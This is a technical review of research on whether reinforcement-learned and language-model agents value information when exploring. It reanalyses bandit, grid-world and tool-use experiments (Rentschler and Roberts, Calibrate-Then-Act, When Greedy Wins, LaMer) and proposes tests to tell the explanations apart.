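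AdA's training may have prevented it from learning this. Bauer and colleagues note that their discount factor could have made AdA short-sighted. A trial lasts between 75 and 300 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward 300 steps away would count for only about 5% of its size. Even if the shortcut were certain to save 10 seconds in each of the seven later trials, the total savings would be worth only about half a second of reward now. An ideal agent with that objective would not look for the shortcut, however many trials it had left. AdA's indifference to the number of trials could then be the correct response to its training objective, and would not show that it was unable to weigh information.

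One task that Bauer and colleagues designed by hand would be a good test of whether AdA responds to the horizon. AdA can see rules that lead to the goal in several steps, but a hidden rule allows a faster route. It could follow the visible rules for a reliable reward or spend some of the trial looking for the hidden one. If AdA took the value of that information into account, it would spend more of its first trial looking when it had six trials than when it had one.

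## Exploration without a reward for later benefit

AdA may have ignored the number of trials because its training gave later trials almost no weight. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts deliberately trained some agents with no credit for reward in later episodes, expecting exploration to stop. Without that credit, agents did much worse in a grid world but about as well on bandits, where their choices still looked exploratory.

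### A language model that plays bandits

Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained language model, on sequences of actions, observations and rewards recorded from random play. They used deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates how much reward will follow each available action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the play was random, the data include exploratory choices regardless of what the network would have chosen, which avoids the problem RL² had in the ten-arm bandit.

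Each bandit had three arms that gave a reward of 1 or 0, and each pull counted as an episode. The grid world was a version of Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal after t steps earned a reward of 1/t. After every episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so a task lasted n episodes on average.

Rentschler and Roberts proposed that exploration needs tasks that repeat, a memory that spans episodes, and credit for later reward. They weakened each in turn. They made tasks repeat less by lowering n, shortened the memory by cutting the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model could look back on, and removed the credit by lowering the discount factor between episodes from 0.9 to 0.

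The next two tables give their scores for the first two changes. Random choices score 0, and an agent that knows the best choice from the start scores 1. The ε-greedy rule takes the arm with the best record except on a fixed share of pulls, when it picks an arm at random.

| Average episodes per task (n) | ε-greedy, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Network, bandit | Network, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
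| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

| Memory in tokens (n = 30) | Network, bandit | Network, grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | – |

The network needed both repetition and memory to do better than chance, but so does any agent that learns, whatever its reason for exploring. Even an agent that never gives up reward for information has to remember which arm gave reward, and remembering doesn't help if the next task has different arms. Removing repetition or memory therefore can't show why the network explored. Only the third change removes something that one explanation depends on and the others don't.

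### Reward that rises with n

The network's score rises steadily with n, but this isn't evidence that it weighs the value of information, because the score also rises for rules that ignore the number of decisions left. The ε-greedy rule chooses at random at a constant rate, yet its score rises from 0.147 at n = 3 to 0.499 at n = 30. Thompson sampling's score rises from 0.092 to 0.614. Any agent that improves during a task spends a larger share of a long task playing well, so its average score rises with n even if it explores in exactly the same way.

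The paper's baselines don't include a purely greedy rule, but we can estimate how one would score. Suppose each arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a task lasts three pulls. The first pull has an expected reward of 1/2. If it succeeds, the greedy rule pulls the same arm again, with an expected reward of 2/3. If it fails, the rule switches to an untried arm, with an expected reward of 1/2. The second pull therefore averages 7/12, and by the same reasoning the third averages 5/8. The total is 1.708, compared with 1.5 for random choices and 2.25 for always pulling the best arm, so the greedy rule scores 0.278.

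The same method gives about 0.54 for ten pulls and, with some approximation, about 0.7 for thirty.

| Pulls | Greedy rule (calculated) | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.325 ± 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.509 ± 0.064 |
| 30 | about 0.7 | 0.704 ± 0.055 |

Rentschler and Roberts don't state how success rates varied or how many pulls each test lasted, so the comparison depends on the assumptions above. Those assumptions do fit the paper's baselines. Under them, Thompson sampling would score 0.106 over three pulls, and the reported score is 0.092 ± 0.025.

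On these figures, the greedy rule, which never gives up expected reward for information, would have done as well as the network, even when training did credit later reward. With three pulls, the greedy rule is the best possible strategy, so an ideal agent would not give up reward for information either. The one exception is the network with a memory of 256 tokens. It scored 0.792 ± 0.054, above the greedy estimate, and may have given up some reward to explore.

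Rentschler and Roberts describe exploration as giving up immediate reward for information that helps later, which is close to the definition of exploration cost. But they measure exploration by total reward, reasoning that agents that explore find better strategies. They do not measure how much reward an agent gives up on any choice.

Under this design, the number of decisions can also make little difference. Each pull has the same chance of being the last, so the expected number of pulls left never falls during a task. The discount of 0.9 multiplies the chance that the task continues, so an agent gets credit for the equivalent of only 6.7 undiscounted later pulls at n = 30, and 1.5 at n = 3. A tenfold increase in n therefore raises the later reward that training credits by a factor of about 4.5.

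### Bandits with no credit for later pulls

When the discount between episodes is zero, training rewards the network only for predicting each arm's immediate payoff. Rentschler and Roberts report that the bandit agents kept exploring "without appreciable reduction in performance", though they give no score for this condition. This result is expected if the network had been earning what a greedy rule earns, since a greedy rule loses nothing when later reward stops counting.

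Their evidence that these agents explored is a graph of how unpredictable the choices were across many trials with the same three arms. Each trial began with a different record of random play in the model's memory. At first the agent chose different arms in different trials, but its choices became more alike as it gathered results.

They explain this as an imitation of Thompson sampling, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. One way to carry out Thompson sampling is to draw a plausible average payoff for each arm, given the evidence, and pull the arm with the highest draw. An untried arm has a wide range of plausible averages, so it often gets a high draw. If the network's estimates behaved like these draws instead of like averages, picking the highest estimate would amount to Thompson sampling, and the agent would explore even though nothing in its training rewarded it for the later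 benefit.

A network that makes no random choices needs some source of variation for this. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model gets it from its long and irregular memory. They cite *Transformers as Stochastic Optimizers*, a theoretical study of transformers, the kind of network that Llama is. The study shows that transformers can produce random numbers, either by extracting randomness from their input or by running a pseudo-random number generator. It does not show that this model does so, and Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established their conjecture theoretically.

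Q-learning gives a reason to doubt this, because it penalizes the squared difference between the estimate and the reward that follows. For an untried arm that succeeds half the time on average, an estimate of exactly 0.5 has an expected squared error of 1/4, while an estimate drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1 has an expected squared error of 1/3. Training therefore pushes the network to estimate the average rather than draw at random.

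Rentschler and Roberts write about sampling from the distribution of rewards, but Thompson sampling samples an estimate of each arm's average reward. The two methods behave differently once the agent knows the arms well. Suppose two arms have known success rates of 0.8 and 0.6. An agent that drew a single reward of 1 or 0 for each arm and broke ties at random would keep choosing the worse arm 40% of the time, while Thompson sampling would never choose it. The agents' choices became more predictable with experience, so any draws they made must have been closer to draws of the average.

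A greedy agent could produce the same graph without making random draws. At the start of a task, all three arms have the same expected payoff, so small errors in the agent's estimates decide which arm it chooses. Different records of random play in memory would cause different errors, so the agent would choose different arms in different trials. Once it has results, its estimates differ by more than these errors, and its choices become predictable.

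The paper also does not specify whether the random play used to pre-fill the agent's memory came from the same task that the agent then faced. If it did, the agent began with information about the arms without having to explore for it. If it came from other tasks, it gave the agent no information about the arms but could still have disrupted its first choices.

The agent's choice after a single pull would help separate the two explanations. If the agent has tried one of the three arms once and it succeeded, that arm has an expected payoff of 2/3, against 1/2 for the others. A greedy agent always pulls it again. Thompson sampling switches to another arm half the time, losing 1/6 in expected reward each time. An experimenter could also vary only the irrelevant part of the memory and read the agent's estimates directly. For the arm that succeeded, estimates that imitate Thompson sampling should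 vary with a standard deviation of about 0.24, while a greedy agent's should stay close to 2/3.

### A network that does imitate Thompson sampling

Networks can learn Thompson sampling without any reward for later benefit, although by a different method. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to name the best arm of a five-armed bandit from records of pulls. They knew the best arm for every training task, and the training objective did not include reward, immediate or later.

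When Lee and colleagues used the network, it assigned each arm a probability of being the best. The program drew an arm according to those probabilities, added the result to the record, and repeated the process. This is Thompson sampling if the network's probabilities are right. They prove the equivalence assuming that the network fits its training distribution exactly and that whoever collected the training records chose arms using only the results so far. Over 500 pulls, the network's regret matched that of UCB and of Thompson sampling itself.

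*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) breaks the procedure into three implicit steps. The network infers how likely each task is given its record, samples one in proportion to its probability, and takes the best action for that task. None of these steps involves the number of decisions left.

So an agent can explore well in a bandit and still put no value on information. However, the randomness in Lee and colleagues' agent comes from the program that draws the arm. When they tested the same network on a fixed record, where exploring had no benefit, they took the most probable arm instead of drawing one. The Q-learning agent always takes the arm with its highest estimate, so all of its variation would have to come from inside the network. The result on supervised training makes the conjecture about Rentschler and Roberts' network more plausible, but it doesn't identify the missing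 mechanism.

### The loss in the grid world

In Frozen Lake, removing the credit for later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 ± 0.074 to 0.408 ± 0.089. This is the paper's best evidence that credit for later reward helps. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that imitating Thompson sampling gets harder when the network has to estimate reward many steps ahead, so the imitation no longer makes up for the missing credit.

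The size of the loss is less certain than the margins suggest. The margins cover 100 test runs, but they probably leave out differences between training runs, since it is very unlikely that the pair trained a model of three billion weights 100 times. Elsewhere the paper reports that its agent closed 55.2% of the gap between random and perfect play, rather than 67%.

Most exploration in this game also gives up no reward, because an agent that has not found the goal earns nothing by staying where it is. If it finds the goal, it earns a reward in the same episode. This may be how the agents without credit for later episodes still reached 0.408.

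Exploring puts reward at risk only once the agent knows a route. Suppose it knows an eight-step route, which earns 1/8, and suspects there is a four-step shortcut, which would earn 1/4 but may end in a hole. If only the present episode counts, the shortcut is worth trying when it has at least a 50% chance of working. With the paper's discount and n = 30, and ignoring any discounting within an episode, a chance of about 12% is enough. Testing agents on maps where the shortcut's chance of working falls between these two values would show whether the credit for later reward made them willing to risk the reward they could already get. The paper gives reason to doubt that it did, since some agents that found the goal early by chance stopped exploring.

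The higher score could also have a cause unrelated to information. Rentschler and Roberts report that the worst failures came from agents that wasted time running into walls. When each step of delay lowers the value of later episodes, an agent has a reason to finish a hopeless episode quickly only if it gets credit for those later episodes.

In their earlier paper, *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found less exploration in a similar setting. They trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake, also by Q-learning and with no credit across episodes. The model learned to avoid holes but often walked the same loop until it ran out of steps. To get good results, they had to force random moves, gradually letting the model choose more of its own moves over the first twenty episodes. They attributed part of the problem to the training records, which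 mixed successes and failures, whereas a new test begins with almost only failures. If transformers trained in this way reliably imitated Thompson sampling, the model should have left its loops without help. They end the paper by proposing a reward that counts future episodes, and the later results in the grid suggest that this helps.

### What each explanation predicts

Experiments that measure only total reward leave open at least four explanations of exploratory behavior. The agent may weigh the reward it gives up by exploring against the value of the information it gains. It may use Thompson sampling. It may follow a routine that suited the horizon it trained on. Or its exploration may be randomness left over from training. The table shows what each explanation predicts when one feature of the task changes, provided the agent can observe the change and its evidence about the arms stays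 the same.

| Test | Weighing price against value | Thompson-like sampling | Routine tuned to the training horizon | Leftover randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one decision left | Gives up nothing | Still tries the unknown arm | Explores as in training | Usual rate of random choice |
| An uninformative arm: its average is known and lower | Never takes it | Never takes it | Takes it if the routine includes it | Takes it at the usual rate |
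| An arm that identifies the best one but is never best | Takes it if the information is worth the price | Never takes it | Takes it only if training made it a habit | Takes it at the usual rate |
| Longer horizon | Pays more | No change | No change | No change |
| Wider spread, same expected payoff | Pays more | Usually tries the unknown arm more often | No change | No change |
| Higher stakes later | Pays more, up to a limit | No change | No change | No change |

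A purely greedy agent gives up no immediate reward in any of these tests. An experimenter has to make the unknown arm look worse than the alternative before the tests begin, to keep the agent from gathering information without giving up reward.

Widening the spread of success rates is the weakest test of whether an agent values information, because Thompson sampling also explores more when the spread is wider. Suppose an arm succeeds half the time on average and the alternative is a guaranteed payoff of 0.58. Thompson sampling tries the arm more often when success rates vary widely, because the arm's rate is then more likely to be above 0.58. An experiment that varied only the spread might not distinguish Thompson sampling from an agent that values information.

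The third row rules out Thompson sampling most directly. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit, the informative arm could never be the best one, and Thompson sampling searched among the ordinary arms even when given correct information about how the task worked. The trained network pulled the informative arm, so it was not imitating Thompson sampling, though it could still have been following a fixed routine. Ruling out both Thompson sampling and a fixed routine would require combining the third row with the first or the last.

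None of the studies above raises the stakes of later choices while holding everything else fixed. Binz and Schulz changed the number of choices, and Norman and Clune changed how much reward the agent loses by exploring. Varying the stakes would be simple in a bandit task, by multiplying the payoffs of later decisions and showing the agent the multiplier. This would also separate the value of information from the number of times it can be used, which both change with the horizon.

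### Different tasks, equally valuable information

An agent could pass most of the tests in the table by storing a separate routine for each horizon or multiplier it encountered in training. A stricter test uses tasks that look different but make information equally valuable. An agent that weighs the value of information should give up the same amount of reward for it in all of them.

When an arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the ideal agent's break-even payoff is 13/22, or 0.591, both in a task with three equal decisions and in a task with two decisions where the second is worth 2.4 times as much as the first. In the two-decision task, an agent that counts only the decisions left would treat them as equal and use a break-even payoff of 0.556. It would therefore refuse the arm at a guaranteed payoff of 0.57, while an agent that accounts for the value of information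 would try it.

Changing the spread gives further matches. For two decisions and an arm that succeeds half the time on average, write v for the variance of its success rate and m for the weight of the second decision. One success raises the expected rate by 2v, and the premium for information is

2mv / (2 + m),

as long as a success would make the unknown arm look better than the guaranteed payoff. Each of these four tasks has a premium of 1/11 and a break-even payoff of 13/22:

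| Task | Decisions | Weight of the last decision | Standard deviation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.289 |
| B | 2 | 2.4 | 0.289 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.369 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 0.246 |

An experimenter could train one network on tasks that each change one feature, giving it the number of decisions, the weight and the spread as input. The training set would include tasks A, B and C. Task D raises the stakes and narrows the spread together, so the experimenter would keep it for the test.

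The network's choices in task D at guaranteed payoffs of 0.57 and 0.60 would then distinguish several ways of handling the input:

- A network that weighs information tries the arm at 0.57 and refuses it at 0.60.
- A network that responds only to the stakes has a break-even payoff of 0.625, so it tries the arm at both.
- A network that responds only to the spread has one of 0.540, so it refuses at both.
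- A network that learned how much each feature changes the price, and adds the two changes together, has one of 0.610 and also tries the arm at both.

Training may not make a network this exact. A wrong choice at 0.60 in task D loses only 0.036 in expected reward, out of a total of about 4.2, so getting the threshold exactly right adds little reward. The experimenter should offer many payoffs instead of two, over many tasks, and estimate where the network switches. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether an error comes from a shortcut that networks tend to learn or varies from seed to seed.

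A learned lookup table could still imitate part of this. A table of the trained tasks has no entry for task D, but a network can fill such gaps by interpolating between similar tasks. The premium for two decisions is also the product of two factors, one that depends on the stakes and one that depends on the spread. A network that stored each factor and multiplied them would get task D exactly right without computing what it would do after a success or a failure.

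The experimenter could expose that shortcut by changing whether the agent can use the information. In task D, the input could indicate that the unknown arm will disappear after the first decision. The stakes and spread stay the same, but no result can affect the second choice, so the break-even payoff drops from 0.591 to 0.5. To learn what the signal means, the network would need training on disappearing arms, but only in tasks with equal stakes and the original spread. If it still tried the arm at 0.57, it would be basing its choice on the stakes and spread. If it stopped, it could still have learned a rule that information about a disappearing arm never has value. A further test could make the arm disappear half the time, which lowers the break-even payoff in task D to about 0.573. An agent following that rule would have a break-even payoff of 0.5, and one ignoring the signal would stay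 at 0.591.

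## Language-model agents and the price of information

A language model's prompt can include both the price of information and the probabilities that determine what the information is worth. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) varied both and compared the choices of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, with those of an ideal agent. In the simplest task, the model made nearly ideal choices once its prompt included the probabilities. In a harder task, where the prompt did not include the probabilities, reinforcement learning did not teach the model to adapt its first move to the price.

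### Checking a box before guessing

The simplest task has three boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so a prize found after two checks is worth γ². The lower γ is, the more each check reduces the reward. Unlike the discount factors used in training, γ is part of the task, and the prompt includes it.

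With two boxes left, one check reveals where the prize is. Checking is therefore worth γ, while guessing is worth q, the probability that the likelier box holds the prize. The agent should guess when q is greater than γ. Ding and colleagues give this as the rule for the whole task, but it is exact only for two boxes. With three, an empty box leaves the agent unsure about the other two. By the full rule, in their appendix, checking the likeliest box is worth

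γ × [q + (1 − q) × V],

where V is what the remaining boxes are worth if the first turns out to be empty. The agent should check when this is greater than q.

In one of the paper's examples, the probabilities are 0.68, 0.28 and 0.04, and the discount factor γ is 0.2. If the agent checks the most likely box and finds it empty, the probability for the next box rises to 0.28/0.32, or 0.875. Checking is therefore worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192, while guessing immediately has an expected value of 0.68, so the agent should guess. If γ were 0.9, checking would be worth 0.87 and the agent should check. The break-even discount factor is 0.708, slightly higher than the 0.68 that the simple rule gives.

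Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with random probabilities and γ drawn from eleven values between 0 and 1. They varied whether the prompt included the probabilities and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before acting.

| Probabilities in the prompt | Written reasoning | Games played as an ideal agent would | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | Yes | 23% | 0.476 |
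| Yes | No | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | Yes | 94% | 0.625 |
| Ideal agent | – | 100% | 0.649 |

The low scores without probabilities are not evidence that the model ignored the price. An agent that doesn't know which box is most likely will name it first only a third of the time, so it can't be expected to match the ideal agent in more than about 33% of games. In the example with γ at 0.2, the model weighed the price against the value correctly with the information it had. It treated the three boxes as equally likely, calculated that guessing was worth 0.333 and that one check followed by a guess was worth 0.133, and guessed.

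Comparing the two rows with probabilities is more informative, because the model had the same numbers in both. Without written reasoning, it tended to check every box before committing. In the same example, it first checked the box with a 4% chance, then the one with a 68% chance. This plan has an expected reward of about 0.05, compared with 0.68 for guessing immediately.

A match rate of 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing immediately is often ideal. It is always ideal when γ is 0.5 or less, which covers six of the eleven values. By a rough calculation, always guessing the most likely box without checking would match the ideal agent in about 72% of games. Checking was therefore ideal in about 28 of the 100 games, and the model departed from ideal play in only six. Even if it should have checked in all six, it still checked in most of the games where checking was ideal.

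This is within-agent scaling, since the same model, with the same weights, bought information at some prices and probabilities and not at others. Neither a single routine nor a table with an entry for each price could do this, because the probabilities changed from game to game. However, the prompt included the reward formula and told the model to balance gathering information against acting in time. The result therefore shows that the model can make the calculation when asked, but it does not show that training gave it a tendency to seek information for later reward.

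### Looking up an answer

In the second task, the model answers factual questions and can look up a passage first. A correct answer is worth 1 without the lookup and γ with it. An ideal agent looks up the passage when γ times its accuracy with the passage is at least its accuracy without it.

When the model always looked up the answer, it got 57.8% of questions right. Suppose it has a 20% chance of answering a particular question unaided, and that average chance after a lookup. Looking up is worth 0.289 when the discount γ is 0.5, so the agent should do it, but only 0.173 when γ is 0.3, so the agent should answer directly. The break-even γ is 0.346 for this question and 0.692 for one that the model has a 40% chance of answering unaided.

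Ding and colleagues used 1,000 questions, many about obscure facts, and drew γ between 0.1 and 0.65 for each. The prompt included γ and the average accuracy after a lookup, but the model had to judge its chance of answering correctly unaided. In the last condition, the prompt also included a calibrated estimate of that chance.

| Agent | Questions looked up | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
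| Never looks up | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always looks up | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model without written reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model with written reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| The same, with calibrated estimate | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

The estimate came from asking the model how confident it was, then using other questions to measure how often it was right at each level of confidence. This correction mattered because the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.618 on average. If the model was always too confident, its stated confidence was about 84% when its accuracy was about 23%. An agent that used 84% in the ideal rule would never look anything up, because a lookup was worth at most about 0.38.

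The model looked up 61% of answers, so it wasn't applying the rule to its stated confidence. Ding and colleagues found that it usually answered if a plausible candidate came to mind and looked up the answer otherwise. It responded only weakly to γ. With the calibrated estimate, it looked up far more answers when γ was high than when γ was low. The estimate mainly changed when the model looked up answers, as its overall lookup rate rose by only four percentage points.

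Even without the calibrated estimate, the model's choices must have reflected some information about which questions it could answer. An agent given only γ and the two average accuracies would look up every answer when γ was above 0.39 and none when it was below. By calculation, it would earn about 0.261, less than the 0.283 that the model earned without the estimate. The estimate added only another 0.010, and Ding and colleagues report no significance test for this task.

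### Training with the price in the reward

Ding and colleagues did not train the model on either of these tasks. They built a third task for training, in which the model writes code to answer a question about a data file. To read the file, the code needs the right delimiter (the character that separates the columns), quote character and number of rows to skip. The model can test any of the three, or run its code on a guess and try again if it fails. Each test and each run multiplies the final reward by its own discount factor.

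An agent can use the filename to guess a file's format. For the file must_eu.csv, the most likely delimiter had a probability of 0.85, the most likely quote character 0.589 and the most likely number of rows 0.607, so all three guesses are right with a probability of 0.30. In the paper's example, each test multiplies the reward by 0.77. The agent can run all three tests before any code, or guess first and run the tests only if the guess fails. If running code once carries the same penalty as four tests, testing first earns an average reward of 0.160 and guessing first earns 0.146. If a run carries only half the penalty of a test, guessing first earns 0.51 and testing first earns 0.40. An agent that always tests first therefore loses reward when the penalty for running code is small.

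One agent was trained by reinforcement learning on 1,400 of these files, at four relative prices for running code. The discounts were in its prompt and affected its reward, but it had to learn what the filenames meant. A second agent was trained the same way, except that its prompt included format probabilities that a small separate network predicted from the filename. The table also includes the model before training.

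| Agent | Tests per file | Code runs per file | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.67 | 1.42 | 0.958 | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 0.945 | 0.240 |
| RL | 2.13 | 1.39 | 0.997 | 0.259 |
| RL, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 0.991 | 0.268 |

Without the probabilities, neither the untrained model nor the RL agent ever ran code before testing, at any price. With them, even the untrained model sometimes ran code first, and it did so less often as the price rose. RL increased the reward but did not by itself teach the model to vary its first move with the price.

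The next table shows where the probabilities helped. It gives the reward of the RL agent with probabilities minus the reward of each alternative. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Price of a code run, in tests | Against RL without probabilities | Against always testing all three | Against always running code first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.022* | 0.085* | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.012* | 0.051* | 0.006 |
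| 2 | 0.003 | 0.017* | 0.015 |
| 4 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.029* |

The RL agent with probabilities earned more than the one without them when running code was cheap, which is when an agent that always tests first should lose the most. When a run cost as much as two or four tests, the two RL agents earned about the same. Each fixed plan did about as well as the RL agent with probabilities at some prices and worse at others.

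### Why reinforcement learning did not teach it

Ding and colleagues conclude that standard RL does not teach sensitivity to the task's costs and uncertainty, while explicit probabilities produce it. The claim about standard RL rests on one task and one model, and they did not train an RL agent on the boxes or the questions. Although the agent always tested first, it may still have responded to the price by running fewer tests when code was cheap. Its average of 2.13 tests is consistent with that.

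The RL agent may have failed because it didn't know the probabilities or because it couldn't use them. The results with the untrained model point to the first explanation, since adding the probabilities was enough to make its first move depend on the price. The separate network also had an easier way to learn the filename clues, because it received the correct format for each file in its training set. The RL agent received only a reward, which depended on everything it had done with that file.

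The model's behavior before training probably made this harder. If it almost never ran code first, training had few chances to reward it for doing so, much as with the recurrent agents that settled on a guaranteed payoff.

Ding and colleagues also varied the quality of the probabilities. When every format had equal probability, the agent's average reward fell to 0.251, slightly below the 0.259 of the RL agent that received no probabilities. So the benefit came from the information the probabilities gave about the file, not from having extra numbers in the prompt. The agent also relied on the probabilities when deciding what to do. When they put high probability on the wrong format, it ran code 2.26 times per file instead of 1.46, and its reward fell to 0.203.

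The trained agent did not always use the prices and probabilities well. For must_eu.csv, where each run cost as much as four tests, the agent compared the two prices and mentioned the probabilities in its written reasoning, then tested the delimiter and the quote character. The delimiter test was worth less than its price, because the delimiter was already 85% certain and each test reduces the reward by 23%. Testing the other two properties and guessing the delimiter would have earned over 10% more in expectation.

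These results suggest that a trained agent can fail to respond to the value of information even if it can weigh price against value, because it has no good estimate of the value. They don't rule out that training could teach the response. Ding and colleagues cite work by Berant and colleagues (2025), which they describe as training policies for asking clarifying questions that adapt to the cost of asking. A further test would be to train the file-reading agent to predict the format as well as to earn reward, then check whether it starts to vary its first move without probabilities in its prompt.

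### Running a trained bandit model six times longer

*When Greedy Wins* seems to test the effect of the horizon, since Sanxing Chen and colleagues trained language models on bandits of 50 pulls and then ran the models for 300 pulls. The models were Qwen 2.5, with three and seven billion parameters. Each bandit had five arms. The arms' average rewards had a standard deviation of 1, as did individual rewards around each arm's average.

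The models were trained in four ways. One used the actual rewards, and another used the chosen arm's true average reward, which is less noisy. A third gave the model a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same arm as UCB. The fourth trained the model directly on worked UCB calculations. After training, the larger model's regret fell to about the level of UCB and Thompson sampling.

Chen and colleagues also counted the runs in which an agent never chose the best arm again after a given pull. The table gives this count for the larger model as a share of 64 runs.

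| Agent | Average reward, first 50 pulls | Average reward, all 300 | Best arm abandoned by pull 50 | Best arm abandoned by pull 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| ε-greedy | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Model before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |
| RL on actual rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| RL on true averages | 0.84 | 1.01 | 3.1% | 6.2% |
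| RL to match UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained on UCB calculations | 0.92 | 1.05 | 6.2% | 6.2% |

The model that learned to match UCB earned more than it had before training, but it abandoned the best arm in 9.4% of runs, which is only six runs. UCB did so in three, and that difference could easily be chance, though the difference between six and zero is unlikely to be.

A rate of zero is not evidence that the untrained model valued information. The ε-greedy rule also has a rate of zero, because it never stops making some of its choices at random. The untrained model kept returning to the best arm partly because it kept trying all the arms. It chose the arm with the best record on only 49% of its first 50 pulls and earned far less than the greedy rule.

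Training sometimes made abandonment less common. The smaller model abandoned the best arm in 12.5% of runs before training, 7.8% after RL on actual rewards, and 1.6% after RL on true averages, but 17.2% after RL to match UCB.

### A bonus that stops growing

The larger model's written reasoning shows how it came to abandon arms. UCB gives an arm a bonus of

C × √(log t / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm, t is the total number of pulls so far, and C is a constant. The bonus for an arm that the agent leaves alone therefore grows with t. In 98% of its written reasoning, the model trained to match UCB used a different bonus:

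C × √(log(n + 1) / n).

This one depends only on n. If the agent stops pulling an arm, its bonus stays the same for the rest of the task.

Suppose one arm has averaged 1.0 over many pulls and another has averaged 0.25 over two. With C at 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used, UCB's bonus for the second arm is 0.70 at pull 50 and rises to 0.83 by about pull 240, when UCB tries the arm again. In a published example, the model set C to 1, which gives the second arm a constant bonus of 0.74. That arm's total of 0.99 is always below 1.0, so the learned rule never returns to it, even if the two pulls were unlucky and it was the best arm.

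In a task of 50 pulls, this difference would not have hurt performance, because UCB wouldn't have returned to the arm by then either. The teacher's choices also made the simpler rule easy to learn. UCB chose the arm with the best record on 83% of its first 50 pulls, so a model could collect most of the reward for matching it by always choosing that arm. The model also made frequent arithmetic errors. When its choice differed from the one its own formula called for, it took the arm with the best record more than 86% of the time.

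This model's training gave it credit only for matching UCB on the current pull, not for exploring to earn later reward. It had copied UCB's exploration bonus, so it could keep exploring without putting any value on what it would learn. The same was true of the bandit agents that Rentschler and Roberts trained without credit for later episodes, which could also explore without valuing the information.

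### What the longer run tests

The prompt lists how many times the model has pulled each arm and the arm's average reward, and the model chooses which arm to pull next. The prompt doesn't include the length of the task, so the model can calculate how many pulls it has made but not how many remain. Running it for 300 pulls therefore tests whether its strategy still works in a longer task, not whether it explores more when it has more time to use the results.

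The training didn't reward attention to the end of the task either. For the models trained on actual rewards or true averages, Chen and colleagues treated the bandit as an endless task and, when they stopped it at pull 50, added an estimate of the reward still to come. An ideal agent with that objective would have no reason to explore less as pull 50 approached. Each step of delay also reduced a reward's weight by 5%, so a reward 50 pulls away counted for about 8% of its size.

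In a second set of tests, Chen and colleagues made each pull less informative by narrowing the spread of the arms' averages and, in some versions, making single rewards noisier. An ideal agent would need more pulls to tell the arms apart, but the models kept choosing greedily and did poorly. The prompt listed only counts and averages, so it gave the models no way to detect the change. To test whether models respond to the value of information, an experimenter could add the spread, the noise and the number of pulls left to the prompt, and train the models on tasks in which all three vary.

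### Three attempts at the same game

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model to use early attempts at a task to do better in later ones. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts and stops at the first success. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. The reward depends only on success, whereas Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, reward exploration directly.

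LaMer's training gives an attempt credit for success in later ones, scaled by a cross-episode discount. At the default of 0.6, a success on the second attempt counts for 60% as much as one on the first, and a success on the third for 36%. Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary RL, which trained on single attempts. Both used Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks that LaMer and the strongest ordinary RL method solved within one, two or three attempts.

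| Task | Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | RL | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | RL | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | RL | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer was worse than ordinary RL on the first attempt and much better after three. We would expect this if the model gave up some chance of immediate success to learn something useful. In Minesweeper, for example, the board stays the same between attempts, so a model that hits a mine can avoid it the next time.

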